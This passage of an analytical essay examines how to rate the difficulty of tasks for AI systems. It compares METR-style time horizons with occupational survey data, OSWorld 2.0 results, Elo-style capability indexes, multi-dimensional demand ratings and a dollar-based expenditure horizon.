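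People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AIs had written them. They also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. The results cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings.

An answer counts as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits, which happened 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve as METR:

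log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27·log₁₀(T)

T is human time in minutes. The formula then gives 60% for the median task of 2.75 hours, which matches the average success rate. Using hours instead would give 71%.

The log-odds of success fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in time, or about 0.08 for each doubling. METR's average slope is 0.6. The slope here is below METR's cut-off of 0.25, so by METR's rule these AIs have no meaningful time horizon on ordinary written work.

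On the fitted curve, the success rate is 70% for tasks of about four minutes, 60% for tasks of about three hours, and 50% for tasks of about 100 hours. Lowering the required success rate from 60% to 50% therefore makes the horizon about 32 times as long. With a slope of 0.6, the same change would make it only 1.6 times as long.

Doubling times are just as misleading here. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. Task length therefore doubled between five and six times over 15 months, yet success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% to a little over 70%. If the success curve had a slope of 0.6, that many doublings would have raised it to about 98%. They note that when the curve is almost flat, the doubling time can be very short with virtually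 no improvement, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

The slope also varies between occupations. In the table, a positive slope means that longer tasks are harder, as in METR's formula.

| Job family | Average human time | Success rate | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 hours | 65.5% | 0.12 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55.1% | 0.10 |
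| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 hours | 55.6% | 0.09 |
| Management | 16.8 hours | 56.0% | 0.08 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 hours | 63.9% | 0.04 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 3.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.02 (could be zero) |
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% | −0.02 (could be zero) |

Half of the 22 job families have slopes that could be zero, and even the steepest slope is less than half of METR's cut-off. Legal tasks have the lowest success rate of any family, but there is no sign that the longer ones are harder, so length doesn't seem to be what makes legal work difficult for these AIs.

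In the row for computer and mathematical jobs, which include programmers, the slope is about a seventh of METR's average. So the difference in occupations can't be the only reason the curve is flat, and something about the tasks or the measurements must also be responsible.

### Noise, or a real difference

Random errors in the times would flatten the curve, because some tasks rated as long would really be short, and some rated as short would be long. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the times would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to explain the gap between the slope in their own data and the slope they get from METR's data, an error they consider implausibly large. Their slope for METR's data is 1.08 per tenfold increase in time, or 0.33 per doubling. METR's own figure is higher, at 0.6 per doubling, probably because METR fits a separate curve to each AI, whereas a single curve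 for AIs of very different ability is flatter.

Smaller errors may matter more than this calculation suggests. About 80% of the reported times fall between half an hour and 25 hours. If the raters were as accurate as METR's own estimators, who come within a factor of four of the true length 80% of the time, about half of the variation in the reported times would be error. The true slope would then be about twice as steep, at 0.16 per doubling. With slightly larger errors, the true slope would reach METR's cut-off.

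Averaging partly avoids this problem, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Success rates are about 55% in the four job families with the longest average times (16 to 21 hours) and about 66% in the four with the shortest (1 to 3 hours), which implies a slope of about 0.14 per doubling. The families also differ in other ways, but this slope is close to the corrected one.

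Mistaken ratings would also flatten the curve. If raters accepted 30% of the answers they should have rejected and rejected 20% of those they should have accepted, the measured slope near a 60% success rate would be half the true one. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias their estimates much. But if rating errors and the error described above each halved the slope, a true slope of 0.33 would be measured as 0.08. The true relation could therefore be strong enough to pass METR's rule, though it would take much more noise to make a slope of 0.6 look this flat.

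The form of the test probably matters at least as much. Raters estimated that the average computer or mathematical task would take a person about 20 hours, but an AI had to write at most 700 words and was given every fact it needed. It didn't have to do much of the work that takes a person's time, such as finding information and trying things that don't work. As with longer videos, a longer job didn't necessarily give the AI more steps to get wrong.

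Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have had the opposite effect, because it would hurt answers on long tasks most. They add that the limit wasn't very restrictive, since 84% of answers were under 600 words. But if a few hundred words could satisfy the rater of a 20-hour task, the rater was judging much less than 20 hours of work.

### Long jobs on a computer

If this explanation is right, human time should predict success again when an AI has to carry out the whole job. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) has 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one, the AI has to file an expenses claim. It must follow a PDF guide, find the correct amount among messy receipts, trace the orders through email and a bank's website, and react to a new email that arrives while it is working. The designers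 wanted the difficulty to come from steps that depend on each other, so they avoided lengthening tasks with repetition.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of the old benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that it completed only 20.6% of those in the new one. If we assume every task has its benchmark's median length, the log-odds of success fall by about 3.0 over 5.6 doublings of task length, a slope of 0.53. That is close to METR's average for software and more than six times the slope for written job tasks.

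The same two points imply a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes. METR gave the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 a software horizon of about 12 hours, roughly 40 times as long. In 2025, software horizons were 40 to 100 times as long as computer-use horizons. This ratio may therefore have stayed roughly the same while both horizons grew, which makes it more stable than one would expect from Scholl's argument.

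This calculation uses only two points, and METR's figure of 12 hours was very uncertain. *OSWorld 2.0* also added difficulties that the old benchmark mostly lacked, such as conflicting records and missing facts that the AI must ask a simulated user about. Some of the fall from 83.5% to 20.6% is presumably due to these difficulties rather than to task length.

The AIs' mistakes suggest the same thing. They forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks, but they rarely had trouble with the controls any more. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors. They struggled most when a task depended on information they had to recover or keep track of themselves. Longer jobs tend to contain more of this information, but a short job can also contain a lot of it. The researchers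 found that tasks people consider easy were often hard for the AIs.

### Work that no program can mark

Programs can check most answers in software, mathematics contests and *OSWorld 2.0*. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl suspects that AIs do unusually well on such “benchmarkable” problems because developers can train on the test. If so, an hour of checkable work may be easier for AIs than an hour of uncheckable work, even when the two are equally hard for people.

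The training method is reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes whatever led to good marks more likely in future. This works best when marking is fast, cheap and accurate. METR accepts that this method creates a problem for test writers, because AI companies can train on anything a program can mark. A test that didn't overestimate real-world performance at all would therefore have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is difficult.

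Automatic marking also affects the choice of tasks. Witkin quotes METR's admission that automatic marking tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments". In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The group warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. If so, a checkable task that takes a person an hour has been getting easier for AIs relative to a hard-to-check task of the same length.

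METR's update of November 2026 included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AIs designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reading and scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a day. An AI with the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found can apparently have an even chance of completing checkable work that takes a person three working days, but still do worse than people at a much quicker judgement.

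These results show that judgement tasks are hard for AIs, but they don't show whether longer ones are harder. Testing that would require similar judgement tasks of very different lengths. The survey by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to such a test, since people rather than programs marked the answers. Its nearly flat curve would make sense if bad judgement can spoil a five-minute email as easily as a week-long report.

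Scholl also distinguishes between knowing what would count as a solution and knowing how to measure progress towards it. He expects to be least impressed when an AI solves a problem for which people knew both, more impressed if they knew only what a solution would look like, and most impressed if they knew neither. Famous open problems in mathematics mostly belong in the middle group, because mathematicians can state the theorem they want to prove but may not be able to tell when they are halfway to a proof.

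### Old theorems and office work

AIs did very well on such problems in the autumn of 2026. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Some of the problems had been open for decades. In November, according to thezvi in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

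The same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it tested six recent AIs on tasks from its own work. No AI met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The AIs reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

The 167 years since Bernhard Riemann's conjecture are calendar time, like the 45 years from Ørsted's compass needle to Maxwell's paper, so it would be misleading to say that AIs can now do 167-year tasks but not the ordinary work of a small research group. Some old problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Mathematicians also invented a great deal between 1859 and 2026 that a person starting today could look up, so proving the theorem now might take far less than 167 years.

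Using the 167 years anyway gives a silly result. At 2,000 working hours a year, 167 years is about 334,000 hours, which is 13.6 doublings above a 27-hour horizon. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula would give the AI about a 1 in 3,500 chance of success.

The length of the proof is no better a measure of difficulty. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the version written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A difficulty rating based on length would have fallen by a factor of about 230, although the theorem hadn't changed.

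Even without exact hours, we can see which kind of task takes people longer. Many able mathematicians spent years on the Riemann hypothesis without proving it, while Epoch's employees regularly finish the sort of work it tested the AIs on. Any one person also had a far lower chance of succeeding with the hypothesis, so it is the more difficult task on von Kriegstein's account too. Yet it is the one that an AI helped to complete. A single exception wouldn't refute the order claim in its loose form, but with 372 other problems it is hard to treat this as a fluke. If difficulty means difficulty for an AI, human time can put tasks from different fields in the wrong order even when the gap is enormous.

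The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the same writer, reports that OpenAI's AI had about 4,000 problems to work on, so it made no reported progress on roughly nine out of ten. AI companies may also have used much more computing power on a famous theorem than Epoch used on an office task. Work that missed Epoch's standard could still have value. When Epoch's staff marked the work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

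Even so, better feedback probably explains much of the contrast. A proof checker can flag a line that doesn't follow, and the AI can revise it until it does. No program can detect that a report emphasises the wrong finding, so the AI would have to notice that itself, and Epoch found that the AIs preferred their own output to better work by people.

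## Other ways to put tasks on a scale of difficulty

If ranking tasks by hours can put a 167-year-old theorem and ordinary office work in the wrong order, another scale might do better. Researchers have inferred a task's difficulty from which AIs succeed at it, rated tasks on many separate demands, and measured them in dollars instead of hours. One could also count how many people can do a task. Each of these scales can compare some tasks that hours can't, but lacks some advantage that hours have.

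### Ratings from wins and losses

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict who will win a game. Chess websites also rate puzzles, by treating each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. If the player's rating is R and the puzzle's is D, the player's chance of solving it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

On a website that rates both players and puzzles, a player rated 1500 has a 24% chance of solving a puzzle rated 1700. If she solves it, the website raises her rating and lowers the puzzle's. After many attempts by many players, the ratings settle near the values that best predict the results. This method doesn't require anyone to time the players or explain what makes a puzzle hard.

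This method is item-response theory in different units, and it works for any tasks that AIs can pass or fail. If several AIs pass half of a set of legal questions and half of a set of programming problems, the two sets are equally difficult for those AIs, and nobody needs to decide how many hours of legal work equal an hour of programming. But the same AIs must attempt both sets. Otherwise, one could add 1,000 points to the ratings of every legal question and every AI that answered them without changing any prediction, so the ratings of the two sets couldn't be compared.

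The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. In the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 AIs on 38 benchmarks to fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The researchers left out AIs with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the rest had enough overlap to be connected. The method can compare AIs from very different years, even when one would fail every question on a hard benchmark and the other would pass every question on an easy one.

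The resulting numbers have no everyday meaning. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to zero, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, absolute values are meaningless by themselves, but differences between AIs are informative.

Even differences between Elo ratings are hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Their Elo rating has risen by the same amount each time, but their mathematical ability may not have.

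Ho and colleagues' index ranks AIs without using human completion times, but they converted its scores into hours to make them easier to understand. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the AIs that had both, and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for the latter.

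Two benchmarks can also have the same difficulty rating even though one is harder than the other for weaker AIs and easier for stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. An AI with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

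Tasks that every AI fails are a bigger problem, because the results give only a lower bound on their difficulty. Suppose the best AI has a capability of zero and α is 1. Its chance of passing a task is 0.7% if the difficulty is 5, and 0.005% if the difficulty is 10. Eight failures in a row are 95% likely in the first case and almost certain in the second, so they hardly help us tell the two apart. Any exact figure for the difficulty comes mostly from the assumptions of the fitting method. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason.

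Human time can be used to rate the difficulty of tasks that every AI fails, but not of tasks that no person has finished.

### Getting hours back from success and failure

Nguyen and Fithian found that ability scores can almost reproduce METR's chart. Their item-response model gives each AI an ability score. When they rescaled these scores to match the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, the R² was 0.996. The rescaled scores were closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were.

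The match wasn't guaranteed, because Nguyen and Fithian's curve for converting human time into difficulty isn't straight. They think its flat stretch makes little difference because an AI's ability score depends on its results on every task. If the curve had been much less straight overall, the match would have failed.

The hours on METR's chart therefore label the axis but have little effect on how the AIs compare. That makes the trend harder to dismiss by criticising the human times, but it also makes a steady trend weak evidence that hours measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been estimating the AIs' ability without intending to. The R² is a little less impressive than it looks, because they chose the scaling to fit METR's horizons, which range from seconds to many hours.

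BRIDGE, a method by Liu and colleagues, predicts human time from latent difficulty. They estimated latent difficulty from which AIs passed each task, using METR's original 170 tasks and tasks from four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, latent difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They then used this relation to predict how long people would need for the tasks in the other benchmarks.

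On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions were between half and double the recorded human time, but the R² was only 0.45. Both figures can be true only if the tasks had fairly similar human times or the few bad predictions were very bad. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, guessing the same typical time for every task would have put about 80% of guesses within that range, and BRIDGE did only about 12 percentage points better.

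The recorded times also come from the first team to solve each challenge, so they reflect the fastest competitors rather than METR's average successful baseliner. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no AI solved, because the difficulty estimates for those tasks would be unreliable. BRIDGE therefore can't estimate how long people would need for tasks that are still beyond AIs.

BRIDGE's predictions for office work look doubtful. GDPval consists of tasks that professionals from 44 occupations designed to resemble their real work, and BRIDGE estimates that people would typically need only 4 to 15 minutes for one. Raters in Mertens and colleagues' survey estimated that the median written job task took 2.75 hours. Some of this gap exists because the two sources cover different tasks. Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro mark the GDPval answers without an expert's answer for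 comparison. If it marked leniently, the tasks would look easier, and BRIDGE's time estimates would be too short.

But we should expect such errors even with perfect marking. BRIDGE uses METR's software tasks to estimate how much human time corresponds to each level of difficulty for AIs. If an hour-long office writing task is easier for AIs than an hour-long programming task, BRIDGE will underestimate how long the writing takes people. Its predictions assume an exchange rate between domains, which Scholl says doesn't exist.

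### Whether difficulty has one main dimension

These results give some support to the view that tasks differ mainly along one dimension of difficulty, at least for AIs. On average, Ho and colleagues' single capability score explained 71% of the variation in AIs' scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. This would be surprising if the benchmarks tested unrelated abilities.

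The choice of AIs probably makes the dimension look more dominant than it is. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at practically everything, because developers have improved many abilities at once. In a group with such large differences, one number will predict most results even if the tasks require quite different skills. Differences between skills are easier to see among AIs of similar overall strength.

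Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They also cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, called "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the best AI of late 2025, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while the Epoch index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, probably because the two projects used different benchmarks.

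Abilities can also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it checked, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have trained less for those conditions.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. An AI with a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect of an AI with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is 155. But Epoch scales all the indexes to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether AIs are improving faster at mathematics than at software.

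### Rating many demands at once

A single number can't show why a task is difficult. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives every question 18 ratings. Eleven are for mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which also make it harder.

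Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0 to "5+" and gives three sample questions for each level. GPT-4o read the guides and rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings on a sample of the questions agreed closely with the consensus of five people. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble when she returns might be rated 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities.

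Zhou and colleagues also gave each of 15 AIs a profile of its abilities. An AI's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. Suppose an AI's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The AI will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the AI's ability is only 2. Reducing each profile to its average would wrongly predict success, because the AI's average ability is higher than the question's average demand.

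These ratings avoid two weaknesses of Elo. An AI's profile doesn't depend on which other AIs took the test, and a question can have a rating before any AI attempts it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the scales because they make different kinds of tasks comparable.

To test whether the profiles predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each AI, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They then gave the model pairs of questions, one that the AI had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. On familiar kinds of task, the model gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success in about 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The model's figure fell to 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks.

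This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. However, the questions were all text and the strongest AI tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the results don't show whether the same profiles would predict which day-long jobs an AI agent can finish.

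These profiles represent human time as a single scale, "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Zhou and colleagues treat it as separate from the mental demands of a question. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one because there are more chances to make a mistake, but they don't require better arithmetic. Ord's model is based on the same reasoning.

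The profiles cover Scholl's four kinds of difficulty unevenly:

- **Physical:** They rate reasoning about space and objects, but not strength or stamina, so they leave out nearly everything that makes digging a canal hard.
- **Computational:** They rate logic, quantities and volume, but "5+" covers everything from a hard exam question to a trillion-digit factoring problem.
- **Interpersonal:** They rate how well one must understand other people, but not whether Putin has any reason to agree. Few of the benchmark questions required much social understanding anyway.
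- **Scientific:** They rate abstraction, relevant knowledge and how unusual a problem is. But a rater has to judge what a correct solution requires, which is hard to do for a law that nobody has discovered.

A profile also doesn't always show which of two tasks is harder. A task with higher ratings on every scale is harder, but if a legal task requires more knowledge and a programming task requires more logic, someone has to decide how much weight to give each. When Zhou and colleagues predict an AI's success, they avoid that decision by deriving the weights from the AI's past results. Those weights can differ from one AI to another, so they don't provide a fixed way to weigh knowledge against logic.

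### Counting the people who can do it

The share of people who can do a task is closer to what we usually mean by difficulty. In Filan's example, it ranks the differential equation as harder than the multiplication, as expected. We can also apply it to juggling, law and chess without converting one kind of effort into another.

But the share depends heavily on who has had the chance to learn. Fewer than one person in 20,000 speaks Icelandic, yet most five-year-olds in Iceland do. If we counted only people with suitable training, we would be measuring something close to the success rate of METR's baseliners. That would still be useful, since METR's human times don't include it.

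The count also needs a time limit, because more people will succeed in a month than in an hour. And it can't distinguish between tasks that nobody can do. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and digging the canal alone would both have scored zero in 2025.

Rarity can also be a bad guide to what AIs find difficult, which is why Rein wants to leave expertise out.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring AIs' ability in money on tasks where the aim is to improve something as much as possible. An AI's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and people would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people at smaller budgets and less at larger ones. This assumes that AIs run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. If that stops being true, people won't overtake the AI at any budget, and it will have no expenditure horizon.

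METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To find out what this progress cost, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements. They had spent about 140 hours on these changes, which produced a total speedup of 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI estimate the hours behind every improvement from its code, then raised the estimates because they were too low for the six improvements covered in the interviews. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

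METR then ran six AIs for up to five days each, with budgets of up to $10,000 for the AIs and the GPUs they used. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest: $3,300 spent on either the AI or people bought a speedup of about 1.3%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup, and rejected some of the others as too fragile.

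These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the estimated human cost tenfold makes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long. At the lowest estimated cost, GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, so the dollar figures are much less reliable than the finding that newer AIs did better than older ones.

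The cost also depends on work that others have already done. Early in the contest, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, because contestants mostly copied or adapted known techniques. METR didn't count the cost of inventing those techniques. Deciding whether to count it is the same problem as deciding whether to count Hartley's work towards Shannon's theory.

### Whether money compares unlike tasks better than time

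Money has a clear advantage over hours because it can include both labour and machines. GPU use made up 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's AI runs, and a time horizon would leave it out. Money also gives more sensible answers for the canal and for factoring. If excavators can move earth for $5 a cubic metre, Scholl's canal would cost about $2 billion. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing for RSA-260 would cost about $235,000. The canal would therefore cost several thousand times as much, and this comparison doesn't assume that anyone would dig it with a shovel or factor the number by hand.

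Money puts unlike tasks on a common scale, but that scale measures cost rather than difficulty. If GPU prices halve, factoring RSA-260 costs half as much, although the mathematics is the same. Wages have the same weakness, as Adam Smith's problem with unequal hours showed. Prices are still good enough for a company deciding whether to pay for people or AIs, which is the decision METR had in mind.

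Prices are less useful for predicting what an AI can do. On SWE-Lancer, the price of a freelance job didn't predict whether AIs would succeed at it. In a trade where everyone earns the same wage and equipment costs little, a task's price is the hours of human work multiplied by that wage, so it can't predict success any better than hours do.

The expenditure horizon also works on a narrower range of tasks than the time horizon, because it requires a score that people can keep improving. METR recommends problems where progress is regular and easy to check. Persuading Putin doesn't meet those conditions, and neither does discovering the laws of electromagnetism, since nobody in 1820 could have estimated the cost of getting 1% closer to Maxwell's equations.
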